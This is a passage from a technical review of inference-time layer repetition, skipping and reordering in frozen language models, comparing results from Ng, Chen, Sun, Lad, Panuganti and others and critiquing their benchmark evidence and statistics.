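Chen and colleagues first illustrate the problem with a tiny network that reduces four input numbers to two, passes them through three residual layers, and computes its answer from the result. Because the hidden state has only two dimensions, they could plot exactly where each kind of repetition sends it. The mean squared error was 0.015 in an ordinary run. At K = 2 it was 0.36 with damped looping and 2.88 with plain repetition, and at K = 8 it was 1.04 and 335. Damping kept the hidden state near the region where the last part of the network works well, while plain repetition moved it away. But even at K = 2, damped looping had 24 times the error of the ordinary run, so the example supports the claim that damping limits harm but not the claim that looping helps.

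Language models show a similar pattern. Running four middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B four times without damping lowered the average score by 10.21 points and raised perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, from about 13 to 1,054. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. In another model, six undamped passes lowered the average score from 55.60% to 37.89%. With damping, Chen and colleagues report stable scores for up to 24 passes, as expected if the total change is the average of the changes from each pass instead of their sum.

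Lys and colleagues tested plain repetition on Gemma 2 2B by running each possible block of layers three times. Every configuration scored below the unmodified model on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two things a sentence refers to, and some scored close to chance. Sukthanker and Cameron found that plain repetition of layers 13 to 19 in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 76.3% to 54.0%. Damped repetition of the same layers, with one further loop inside the block, did not noticeably lower accuracy.

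All three groups give much the same explanation for the damage: extra passes produce hidden states unlike those that occurred in training. They differ a little on where it happens. Chen and colleagues point to the exit from the block, where later layers receive a state from too far along the path. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* attributes most of the inefficiency that remains in Ng's models to the re-entry, where the last layer of the block feeds the first. Ng suggests training the layers at that junction a little, but has not tried this himself. Damping softens both transitions, so its success does not show which account is right. In the example, the second damped pass starts from 1.25 instead of 1.5, which is closer to the 1 that the block normally receives, and the later layers then get something closer to 1.5.

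In the example, repeated plain passes bring the hidden state ever closer to 2, giving 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. It converges because g is a contraction, a function that brings any two inputs closer together. Chen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B using Anderson acceleration, which speeds up convergence by extrapolating from recent states. At its worst, Anderson acceleration scored 18 points below damped looping, so the block is probably not a contraction in any useful sense.

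Undamped looping evidently hurts performance by changing the hidden state's direction as well as increasing its length. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the state to a fixed length after each of three undamped passes, the score was still 13 points below that of damped looping.

### Keys and values on the extra pass

A second pass through a layer produces a second key and value for the same token, so the developer must decide what to do with them in the KV cache.

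The simplest solution is to treat each pass as a separate layer with its own cache. Ng's models work this way even when the two passes share weights, and Sukthanker and Cameron do the same. A token on its second pass then attends to what earlier tokens produced on their second pass. This takes more memory. In the models that Sukthanker and Cameron looped, the cache per token grew by a quarter to a third. Three quarters of the layers in these Qwen3.5 models use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing list. In those layers, each pass needs its own summary.

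Chen and colleagues keep only one set of cache entries for each token. The standard software adds an entry every time a layer runs, so three passes would leave three entries for one token, and later tokens would attend to all of them as if the text were longer than it is. To prevent this, their program records the length of the cache before each pass, lets the pass read the entries of earlier tokens, and then deletes the entries the pass added. After the loop, one more run through the block writes a single permanent entry per layer. The program discards the hidden state from this run and passes the one from the loop to the later layers.

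The permanent entry can come from the hidden state before the loop or after it. If it comes from the state before the loop, the block stores exactly the entries that the unmodified model would store for the same text, and the loop affects only the hidden state passed to later layers. If it comes from the state after the loop, the loop also affects what later tokens read inside the block.

On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a damped loop gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro with cache entries from before the loop and 1.00 with entries from after it. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the entries from after the loop did better, with a gain of 0.80 points compared with 0.20. Storing no entries for the block lowered scores by 8.86 points on MMLU-Pro and 23.40 on MBPP, because generated tokens could no longer attend to earlier text in those layers. Cache handling can thus change a score as much as the loop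 itself does, and it also differs between Ng's experiments and those of Chen and colleagues.

### Why Ng's blocks may be exceptions

Ng's results seem to contradict this, because he used plain repetition and still raised scores. Part of the explanation is that he tried every block in two models and reported the best. Repeating the best of several thousand blocks can help even if repeating a typical one does harm. Chen and colleagues mostly tested a few layers in the middle of the stack, while Sukthanker and Cameron applied plain repetition to a block they had chosen for damped looping.

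Selection does not explain the result for Gemma 2 2B, because Lys and colleagues also tried every block in that model and found none that helped. But they ran each block three times, while Ng normally ran his twice. Ng said on Hacker News that the search in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* had included repeating the same block several times, and that this did not help. The worst failures that Chen and colleagues report also come from four or more passes.

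Their evidence against undamped looping is much weaker for exactly two passes. In one of their tables, undamped looping of layers 12 to 15 in Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.51 points above the unmodified model, almost the same as damped looping at 0.55. This result covers only one block, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that undamped looping gets steadily worse as passes are added. The 22-point loss in Qwen3-8B shows that undamped looping can also do severe damage. However, Eyal and colleagues often saw gains from duplicating early attention steps without any damping.

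Model size may matter too. Ng's models had 72 and 27 billion parameters, while the plain-repetition failures above come from models with 8 billion or fewer. He suspects that the stages of processing are less cleanly separated in small models. A simpler possibility is that a block in a larger model changes the hidden state less. If g in the example moved its input only a tenth of the way towards 2, one pass would give 1.1 and two would give 1.19, so even plain repetition would stay within 0.09 of the value that the later layers were trained on. None of these experiments compares the size of the change across models, so this is only a guess.

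Damping might still improve on Ng's best blocks. Chen and colleagues searched blocks of three, four or six layers near the middle of smaller models, with plain repetition as an option, and none of the winning configurations they list uses it. That favours damping even when the best blocks are selected, but they tried only those block sizes. Ng does not report a damped scan of either of his models. A damped second pass could increase his gains, or it could remove them if they depend on moving the hidden state further than one pass does.

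## Which layers can be repeated, skipped or reordered

Ng's best blocks came from the middle of the stack, and he reports that repeating early or late layers breaks the model. In the summer of 2024, before he published his method, two groups had found a similar pattern by skipping, swapping and reordering the layers of frozen models. The models still worked after surprisingly large changes to the middle layers, but not after similar changes to the early or late layers.

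### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett et al., 2024) compares the middle layers to a line of painters passing a canvas along. Each painter adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on unchanged. If they all understand a half-finished picture in the same way, removing one painter or changing their order should not ruin it.

The experiments mostly used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. The first ones skipped a single layer or swapped it with the next. Skipping an early layer was catastrophic for word prediction on LAMBADA, while skipping a middle one did little damage. Later experiments altered a range of layers centred on the midpoint of the stack. Each altered version's score is the median of its results on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and WinoGrande, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the unmodified model's performance. The table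 lists six versions from least to most harmful.

| Version | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | As in "Parallel" below, but the average goes through the same layers three times |
| Random order | Each layer runs once, in shuffled order (mean of ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | Each layer runs once, from last to first |
| Parallel | All layers receive the same hidden state, and the model averages their outputs |
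| Skip | None of them runs |
| Middle repeat | The centre layer runs in place of every other |

Running the layers in reverse order worked better than skipping them, so a layer can contribute usefully even when its input comes from a different layer than usual. A random order worked better still, probably because it leaves about half the pairs of layers in their original order, while reversal flips every pair.

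Running M layers in parallel and averaging their outputs turns x into

x + (1/M) Σ fₙ(x),

where the sum covers the M layers. Each layer's addition therefore shrinks to 1/M of its size. Sending the result through the same layers again improved the scores. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers act only once others have done their part, as a painter who specialises in wheels may wait for a car to appear. There is a plainer explanation: if each pass takes 1/M of every addition, it takes about M passes to restore the usual total. This would account for their finding that the best number of passes rose roughly in proportion to M.

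"Middle repeat" replaces the centre layer's neighbours with copies of it, so their contributions are lost, whereas Ng's method adds a second pass and removes nothing. Scores under middle repeat fell quickly to the level of guessing. When Sun and colleagues skipped five layers of Llama2-7B, the hidden states at different depths kept the same pattern of similarity as in the full model, but when they ran the centre layer in those five places instead, the states became less alike. Skipping only omits some layers' additions to the hidden state, while a repeated layer probably adds much the same change each time. The middle layers must therefore do different work from one another, even though they can process one another's output.

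Sun and colleagues also tried a method closer to Ng's, running layers of Llama2-7B two or three times, but the modified model performed worse than the original. So a layer that tolerates rearrangement isn't necessarily worth repeating. If a layer barely changes the hidden state, skipping or repeating it does little harm, but repeating it may not help much either.

Scores on GSM8K (mathematics) and ARC (science) fell fastest in most versions. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, where scores fell steeply. In one example, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but miscalculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. One example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that calculation needs several layers to act in order within one pass.

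The pattern held fairly well in other models. Skipping the same proportion of layers had a similar effect in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mistral-7B behaved like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between hidden states from every pair of layers to find where the middle begins and ends. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, they found four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle, and the last one or two layers. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the number of early layers grew with the total number of layers, but there was always just one late layer. In these experiments, the middle therefore includes most of the model's layers.

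### Four stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers throughout four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then compared the next-token predictions on ordinary text with those of the original models. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which agrees with the results for Llama2-7B.

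Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that moves each token's vector into the form the rest of the stack uses. Without it, every later layer receives unfamiliar input. They suggest that several middle layers contribute to the same prediction, and that later ones can make up for a missing contribution. The last layers may be sensitive because few or no layers remain after them to correct a mistake. Swapping the last two layers ruined some models but left most of GPT-2's predictions intact.

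From these results and measurements on 16 models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, they propose four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early attention heads look mostly at the last few tokens and combine pieces of words. One head in Pythia 2.8B, for example, joins the pieces of words such as "refurbishments".
2. **Feature engineering.** The model works out what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states to judge whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, although the unembedding matrix still gave very uncertain predictions when they applied it there.
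3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, the predictions narrow. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common and peak at about 85% of the model's depth.
4. **Residual sharpening.** Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it, and the model settles on its output.

The stages describe average behavior. Lad and colleagues warn that their boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

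Lad and colleagues also repeated layers, running each of five consecutive layers twice in a row. Doing this in the later half of the model made its predictions more certain, and benchmark scores improved when the repeated layers lay at 80–90% of the depth. This conflicts with the idea that only the middle layers are worth repeating. They think sharper predictions probably caused the improvement, but greater certainty need not change which answer a model ranks first, so the extra passes must also have reordered some answers. The model never jumps back to an earlier layer under this method, which may be why repeating late layers did no harm.

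### The same sentence in eight languages

Ng explains the division differently. He guesses that the early layers translate text into a common internal form and the late layers translate it back. Others had already found signs of such a form. Wu and colleagues found that a model's first layers process each language or type of data in its own way and that later internal layers use shared representations, according to MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data*. Lad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wendler and colleagues on whether Llama models work internally in English. After reading Ng's first post, Evan Maunder fed a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64. The hidden states for the three versions converged within a few layers, stayed almost identical through the middle, and diverged at the end, according to *LLM Neuroanatomy II*.

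In a third post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, Ng (2026) extended the comparison to 64 sentences. (The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis is the idea that the language people speak shapes or determines what they can think.) He wrote one sentence on each of eight topics, including photosynthesis, soup and contract law, in each of eight languages: English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. He calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of sentences at every layer. Of the 2,016 pairs, 224 share a topic but not a language, 224 share a language but not a topic, and 1,568 share neither.

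Raw similarities are hard to interpret because all hidden states at a given layer have a lot in common, whatever the text. Ng therefore used per-layer centring, which subtracts the layer's mean hidden state from each hidden state before comparing them.

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The first is always 10, the second is 1 for science and −1 for poetry, and the third is 0.5 for English and −0.5 for Chinese. The four possible hidden states are then (10, 1, 0.5), (10, 1, −0.5), (10, −1, 0.5) and (10, −1, −0.5).

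| Pair | Raw similarity | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different language | 0.995 | 0.6 |
| Same language, different topic | 0.980 | −0.6 |
| Different topic and language | 0.975 | −1 |

The shared 10 makes every pair look nearly identical until centring removes it. But centring also makes some values negative. The centred vectors must add up to zero, so if some pairs point the same way, others have to point in opposite directions. A negative value therefore does not show that the model is actively pushing two sentences apart, and only the order of the three values is informative.

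In Qwen3.5-27B, the centred curves fluctuated in layers 0 to 5, where sentences in the same language were more alike. From about layer 10 to layer 45, sentences on the same topic were more alike, so a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis resembled a Japanese one on the same topic more than a Hindi one about cooking. After that, language became more important again. Ng found the same three phases in the mixture-of-experts models MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B. When he plotted the 64 sentences along the two directions in which they differed most, they formed eight clusters by language in the early layers, eight by topic in the middle, and eight by language again at the end.

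Ng takes this to mean that language has almost vanished from the middle layers. His average similarities for Qwen3.5-27B support a weaker claim:

- 0.902 for the same topic in different languages
- 0.891 for the same language on different topics
- 0.829 for pairs that share neither

On these averages, sharing a language raises similarity nearly as much as sharing a topic does. Ng labels the values as centred, but they are probably raw, because they average 0.84 over all pairs and centred vectors of similar length would average close to zero. They also resemble the raw values from his earlier test with four sentences. If the averages cover all the layers, they do not contradict the curves, because they combine the middle layers with those at the two ends, where language matters more. But a plot of two directions can't rule out language information in the thousands of others.

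Ng ran a harder test with 12 topics in physics, mathematics and economics, each written as an English sentence, a Python function and a formula in LaTeX (used for typesetting mathematics). The Python code used single-letter variables, so no words in 0.5 * m * v ** 2 hinted at kinetic energy. For about the first 25 layers, the type of notation mattered more than the topic. Topic then mattered slightly more between about layers 27 and 33, and notation dominated again from layer 52. This is better evidence for shared meaning than translated sentences are, because models are unlikely, in Ng's view, to have trained on matched translations between code and formulas. But topic's advantage is much smaller, and spans far fewer layers, than it does for natural languages.

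### Does the shared space predict where repetition helps?

Ng writes that the region where topic dominates matches the blocks worth repeating "almost perfectly". He reasons that layers in this region receive and produce hidden states in the same language-neutral form, so an earlier layer can take a later layer's output as input. Near the ends of the network, jumping back would give a layer hidden states in a different form from the one it normally receives.

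Ng judged the match by eye and gives no score for it. In Qwen3.5-27B, the region spans layers 10 to 45, or 56% of the stack, and contains the four blocks that did best on the validation set, all between layers 26 and 34. A region covering more than half the model would contain the best blocks fairly often by luck, though, and it gives no reason to prefer layer 33 to layer 15. One configuration that raised the scores also repeated layer 51, which lies outside the region. When Ng published the comparison with Qwen3.5-27B, he was still scanning MiniMax M2.5 and other models. Similar curves in four models support the idea of a shared space, but testing the prediction requires comparing each model's curves with its own scan.

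One could test the prediction by ranking the layers by how far topic outweighs language, ranking them again by how much repeating each one helps, and correlating the two rankings. The second ranking would need better data than Ng's short tests. When he repeated single layers and tested them on 16 EQ-Bench scenarios, the largest gain was 0.0131, from layer 27. This short test evidently failed to identify layer 33, even though repeating it alone gave most of the benefit on the validation set.

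The reasoning also has a gap, because Ng's curves compare different sentences at the same layer, while whether the output of layer 51 suits layer 45 depends on how similar the states are at different layers. Centring also removes each layer's mean, and a mismatch between two layers could lie in those means. Sun and colleagues measure the similarity between layers more directly. Their results and Ng's both show that the layers at the ends differ from those in the middle, so both could be right about where repetition is safe even if language neutrality isn't the reason.

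### Predicting useful blocks without a benchmark

Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tried to find useful blocks from the hidden states alone. The program feeds a model 10 to 50 short texts and records how far each layer moves the hidden state:

dᵢ = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖

In the first few layers, this distance can differ by a factor of 10 to 50 between neighbours, and then it settles down. Panuganti's hypothesis is that the model's internal representation takes its final form where the distance settles, and that a second pass there refines it. Each candidate block gets a stability score:

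S = 1.5 z(gradient) + z(growth) + t(transition) + 0.5 z(rank)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the model's average. The first term is high when d changes little from layer to layer within the block, and the second is high when variance grows at a typical rate. The third is a bonus if the layers just before the block change the state much more than the block does. The fourth measures how many dimensions the changes cover. A separate anomaly score is higher for blocks that change the state unusually strongly. The program rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and ranks each block by the higher one. The procedure takes under five minutes without a graphics card. According to Panuganti, a full search takes 7 to 25 hours with one.

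It picked an early and a late block in all nine models for which Panuganti reports predictions. In eight of them, the late block is the last three layers. One might expect this from a score that is higher for larger changes, because Lad and colleagues found that the additions from feed-forward steps grow towards the end of the stack. The picks alone therefore don't show that useful blocks exist in both places, and Panuganti checked the picks by repeating layers in three models.

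An existing scan of 42 configurations of Phi-4, which has 40 layers, had found that (6, 11) was the best block. This block ranked 6th of 114 candidates by stability score, but 93rd by anomaly score alone. However, Panuganti designed the combined score after studying models whose useful blocks were already known, so the result for Phi-4 is not an independent test.

The best of ten blocks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was (3, 6), and the best of twelve in Mistral-7B-Instruct was (2, 5). Panuganti says the program ranked both first for stability, but the paper's list of predictions gives (6, 11) for Qwen2.5-7B and (3, 6) for Mistral. The Mistral blocks overlap, but the two Qwen blocks have no layer in common. This weakens the claim that the top predictions always came within two layers of the best block. The search moved in steps of five layers, so it could not confirm Panuganti's claim that shifting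 a useful block by one layer destroys the benefit. In Ng's validation results, four overlapping blocks with different boundaries gave similar gains.

The gains are uncertain too. Repeating (2, 5) raised Mistral's reasoning score from 29.4% to 70.6%, but these percentages are what 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17 would give, and the other reasoning scores in the paper also fit a test of 17 questions. Panuganti then used 250 questions from GSM8K and BBH:

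| Model | Unmodified | With a repeated block | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Mistral gained 41 percentage points on the short test and lost almost 6 on the longer one. Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models and harms those with 7 billion parameters or more, but Ng's results suggest the opposite. The trend within the Qwen family is weak, because one question decided the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B and four decided it for Qwen2.5-7B. Panuganti did not test models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, where Ng found gains.

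The useful blocks also lie at very different depths:

| Model | Block | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | (2, 5) | 6–16% | Panuganti |
| Phi-4 | (6, 11) | 15–28% | Panuganti |
| Qwen3.5-27B | (26, 34) | 41–53% | Ng |
| Qwen2-72B | (45, 52) | 56–65% | Ng |
| Phi-4 | (33, 39) | 83–98% | Panuganti |

Differences in models and tests could explain much of this. Panuganti reports that the early block in Phi-4 improved both reasoning and mathematics, while the late one improved reasoning but lowered the mathematics score by 3.96%. The early blocks mostly start after the first few layers, whose output is still changing irregularly, so these results do not contradict the finding that the very start of the stack is sensitive. Ng's own sweep of Qwen3.5-27B also found an early layer that helped. Running layer 10, which is 16% of the way up, three times instead of once raised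 the arithmetic score by 0.0774, more than any other single layer did, and left the EQ-Bench score almost unchanged.

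## Whether the gains spread across tasks

Repeating layer 10 of Qwen3.5-27B raised its arithmetic score and left its EQ-Bench score almost unchanged, while repeating other blocks raised both. If a second pass gives a model something general, such as more time to reason, a useful block should help on most tasks that need it. If it strengthens one ability, the best block should differ between tasks. Experiments on frozen models give some support to each view, partly because the largest gains come from the smallest tests.

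### The arithmetic and EQ maps of Qwen2-72B

In the arithmetic map of Qwen2-72B, where the repeated block ended mattered much more than where it started. Ng saw scores improve for blocks starting at almost any layer, as long as they ended before about layer 60. Of the 3,240 possible blocks, 1,830 end at or before that point, so more than half may have helped. Repeating almost any of the last 20 layers lowered the score.

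The EQ-Bench map looked quite different. Repeating any of the last ten layers had almost no effect, and elsewhere the gains came in patches separated by losses. One patch of gains was around i = 45 and j = 55.

The arithmetic gain barely counts as localised. So many blocks help when repeated, including some very long ones, that the gain may come from almost any extra computation. It may also come from Ng's scoring rule, since a model can score higher just by dropping fewer digits.

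Ng chose (45, 52) because it had the highest sum of the changes in arithmetic and EQ-Bench scores. In an invented example, suppose 1,800 blocks each add 5 points in arithmetic and 50 of them also add 4 points on EQ-Bench. One of those 50 will have the highest sum. It looks like a block that serves both abilities, but its location depends only on the EQ-Bench gains. Something similar probably happened in Qwen2-72B, since (45, 52) is close to the EQ patch and well inside the broad arithmetic region.

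Chance alone can also produce a gain on both tests. If the tests were unrelated and every block had an even chance of raising each score, about 810 of the 3,240 blocks would raise both, and a search for the highest sum would almost certainly pick one of them. A gain on both tests is therefore much weaker evidence of a general effect when the block comes from such a search than when it was chosen in advance. The leaderboard scores are better evidence because Ng did not use those benchmarks in the search, although two of the six accounted for nearly all of the average gain.

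### A patch in GLM-4.7

Ng's clearest example of an effect specific to one task comes from GLM-4.7. Among the blocks that start at layer 35, those that end before 43 did nothing for arithmetic or made it worse. The four blocks from (35, 43) to (35, 46) gave solid gains, but the gain collapsed at (35, 47). The EQ map doesn't show a similar cluster of gains.

Ng concludes that these layers form an arithmetic circuit that works only when run in full, and that layer 46 belongs to a different circuit. But changing where a block ends also changes which layer feeds the start of the block on the repeat. In (35, 46), layer 45 feeds layer 35, while in (35, 47), layer 46 does. If the output of layer 46 happens to be a poor input for layer 35, the gain would vanish at the same place regardless of which layers do the arithmetic.

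The patch shows only a single dissociation, because Ng describes no block in GLM-4.7 that changes EQ and leaves arithmetic alone. He also gives no scores for the patch. The four successful blocks share eight layers, so they hardly count as four separate confirmations.

Repeating layers improved arithmetic across a broad region of Qwen2-72B but only in a narrow region of GLM-4.7, so the task alone doesn't determine how broad the region is. Ng adds that in smaller models he never found one region that helped across tasks, although he could improve one ability at the expense of another.

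### Three layers of Devstral-24B

The most striking single gain comes from a Hacker News thread by xlayn (2026), *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. Using a program called llm-circuit-finder, xlayn applied Ng's method to Devstral-24B and repeated layers 12 to 14, which is (12, 15) in Ng's notation. In the logical deduction test, which comes from BBH, the model reads a description of the order of five objects and picks which of five statements is true.

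| Test, 50 questions each | Unmodified | Layers 12–14 repeated | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH logical deduction | 0.22 | 0.76 | 27 |
| GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.64 | 8 |
| MBPP | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3 |

A difference of 27 answers in 50 is far too large to be sampling error. The GSM8K gain is less certain, at about one and a half standard errors assuming the two runs are independent, and three more MBPP answers could easily be luck. xlayn first announced that nothing had got worse. Two days later, after a fuller run, xlayn reported a much better GSM8K score and small losses in the other categories.

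The unmodified model did no better on logical deduction than guessing among five statements, which gives 0.20, although it solved 72% of the programming tasks. It may have been guessing, or it may have reached the right answer and stated it in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. The model is given worked solutions and can write out its reasoning, and the program then looks for the answer in a set phrase. The GSM8K scores also come from a strict rule that accepts only one wording. If repeating three layers made the model copy the format of the examples more faithfully, both scores would rise without any change in its reasoning ability.

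The scores alone can't settle this, but the model's written answers could, by showing how many of the 39 failures contained the correct choice in some other form. Another test would be to compare the probabilities the model gives to the five choices. A commenter called 4bpp proposed skipping the same layers instead of repeating them. If the layers help with reasoning, skipping them should lower the score. If they contain something that interferes with reasoning, skipping them might raise the score about as much as repeating them did.

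The way xlayn chose the block is another reason for doubt. xlayn first looked for the best result on arithmetic and EQ, as Ng had done, and got a model that was no better on other tasks. A better model appeared only after xlayn added a short reasoning test to the search. The test's questions came from the same benchmarks that xlayn later used to judge the result, so the search set and the validation set were not clearly separate. However, xlayn tried only about ten configurations, so luck is less of a worry than in a scan of thousands.

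The other large gain is for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where repeating layers 7 to 9 raised the score on the reasoning test from 76% to 94%. Those percentages match 13 and 16 correct answers out of 17, so the gain is probably three questions.

xlayn posted a scan of Phi-4, while it was still running, that gives three scores for each of 38 blocks. Twelve blocks raised the arithmetic score when repeated, and ten of these also raised the EQ score. Thirteen of the other 26 raised the EQ score. Blocks that help with one of these tests therefore seem somewhat more likely to help with the other, at least in this model. All four blocks that start at layer 6 raised both scores.

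Of the ten blocks that improved both arithmetic and EQ, one raised the reasoning score, three left it unchanged and six lowered it. This is weak evidence that gains on Ng's two tests don't carry over to reasoning, because the test had few questions and the unmodified Phi-4 got 16 out of 17 right (94.12%). A block could gain at most one question, and five of the six losses were of a single question. The scan's combined score adds the EQ and reasoning changes and leaves out arithmetic. One reasoning question adds 5.88 to it, while the largest EQ gain in the table is 1.88, so block (6, 11) ranked first because of one reasoning answer.

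xlayn also reports that different ways of repeating the same layers help different abilities: a second pass helps with mathematics, a third with judging emotions, and running each layer twice in a row produces a specialist in mathematics. The thread contains no scores for this. If it is right, it counts against the idea that each block serves one ability, because the ability that gains would depend on the number and order of passes as well as on the layers.

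### Damped loops, benchmark by benchmark

Damped looping produces smaller changes, but researchers have measured them on many more questions. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, that Chen and colleagues report for three models. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge in science, medicine or everyday matters. A dash means they list no result.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
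|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +2.64 | −1.36 | – |
| GPQA, main set | +2.01 | +1.79 | +0.22 |
| GPQA, Diamond set | – | – | −1.51 |
| SuperGPQA | – | – | +0.70 |
| MMLU | +1.30 | −0.63 | 0.00 or +0.79 |
| SciQ | +1.80 | – | +0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.06 | – | +1.14 |
| MedMCQA | +0.73 | – | – |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.60 | – | – |
| ARC-Easy | – | – | +0.34 |
| C-Eval | +0.52 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | – | – | +0.49 |
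| OpenBookQA | +0.40 | – | – |
| HellaSwag | – | – | +0.19 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | – | – | −0.02 |

The first two columns show the best settings that Chen and colleagues found for each benchmark. In their main text, they say they used one recipe everywhere and did not tune it for individual benchmarks, but in an appendix they describe a search that tried about 720 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. Qwen1.5-MoE gained 2.30 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.72 on CommonsenseQA and 1.60 on OpenBookQA, but with three different (though overlapping) blocks, so these results don't show that any one block helps on all three.

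Qwen3-4B-Instruct gives better evidence. Six of its nine gains, from 0.52 to 2.64 points, come from the same settings, three damped passes through layers 15 to 18. But the full list of gains leaves out benchmarks with a clear loss, so it can't show how often those settings lowered scores.

For the 30-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues chose which block of layers to repeat before they saw any scores. The gains are much smaller, and only CommonsenseQA rises by more than a point. The full results leave out at least seven of the 19 tasks because they include only benchmarks on which at least one of two looping methods gained. The two MMLU figures differ only in the rule for reading the model's answer, so here too whether there was a gain depends on the format. The GPQA results are similarly fragile, because the rise of 0.22 points on the main set is one question out of 448 and the fall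 of 1.51 points on the Diamond subset is three out of 198.

Chen and colleagues report results for 45 model-benchmark pairs. Scores rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 pairs, fell by more than 0.3 points in six, and changed by 0.3 points or less in the other twelve. They say the losses are mostly on knowledge tests in small models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, that were partly distilled from larger ones.

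Chen and colleagues also found that repeating a block of layers can raise the average score over many tasks without improving the score on another. They screened blocks by their average over 16 tasks, then tested the best ones on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. Repeating layers 8 to 11 of Qwen3-0.6B raised the average by 1.33 points but lowered MMLU by 1.21. Repeating layers 7 to 10 of Qwen3-1.7B raised the average by 0.92 and lowered MMLU by 1.38. They rejected both blocks. The blocks they kept also improved MMLU, though by less than they improved the 16-task average. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was 1.05 points on the 16 tasks and 0.34 on MMLU.

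Within MMLU, they argue that the gains concentrate in difficult scientific and quantitative subjects. When they looped layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over the 57 subjects fell by 0.11 points, but college physics rose by 5.88, high-school mathematics by 5.56 and abstract algebra by 4.00. With so many subjects, a few would rise by several points through chance alone, especially since some of the tests are short. The rise in college physics amounts to six questions. But high-school mathematics also rose by 5.18 points in the instruction-tuned version of the model, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that subject. Jurisprudence, medical genetics and security studies also gained, so the pattern is not consistent.

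### One block, chosen on one benchmark

Lys and colleagues ran a simpler test of transfer. For each model, they used WinoGrande to choose a block of layers, then kept that block for every other benchmark. In Gemma 2 2B, the block was layers 10 to 13. The table gives the changes for the uniform rule, their most reliable method, which averages the saved hidden states.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
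|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (used to choose the block) | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | – |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

Every change in score is smaller than that score's standard error. But the looped and ordinary models answered the same questions, so the uncertainty of the difference between their scores is usually smaller than that of either score. Leaving out WinoGrande, the two Gemma models have eight gains, one loss and one tie. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight gains in nine changes would happen about 2% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because both Gemma models answered the same questions.

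Repeating a block chosen for resolving pronouns seems to help Gemma a little with science questions, school mathematics and general knowledge. Llama 3 8B gained on only one of the four new benchmarks and lost on the other three. Its MMLU score without the repetition was 34.50%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing and well below the 53.93% of the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, so that test may not have measured its knowledge properly.

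### A different path for every question

Each model discussed so far used the same path for a whole benchmark. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for a separate path for each question in tests of mathematics and common sense. A path could skip some layers and repeat others.

Li and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. The search starts from the ordinary order of layers, changes it step by step, and tests each resulting path on the question. Most trials are variations of paths that have done well, but some are of paths that have hardly been explored. The search found a correct path for more than 60% of the questions that the unmodified model had got wrong. It also found a shorter path that gave the right answer for more than 75% of the questions the model had got right.

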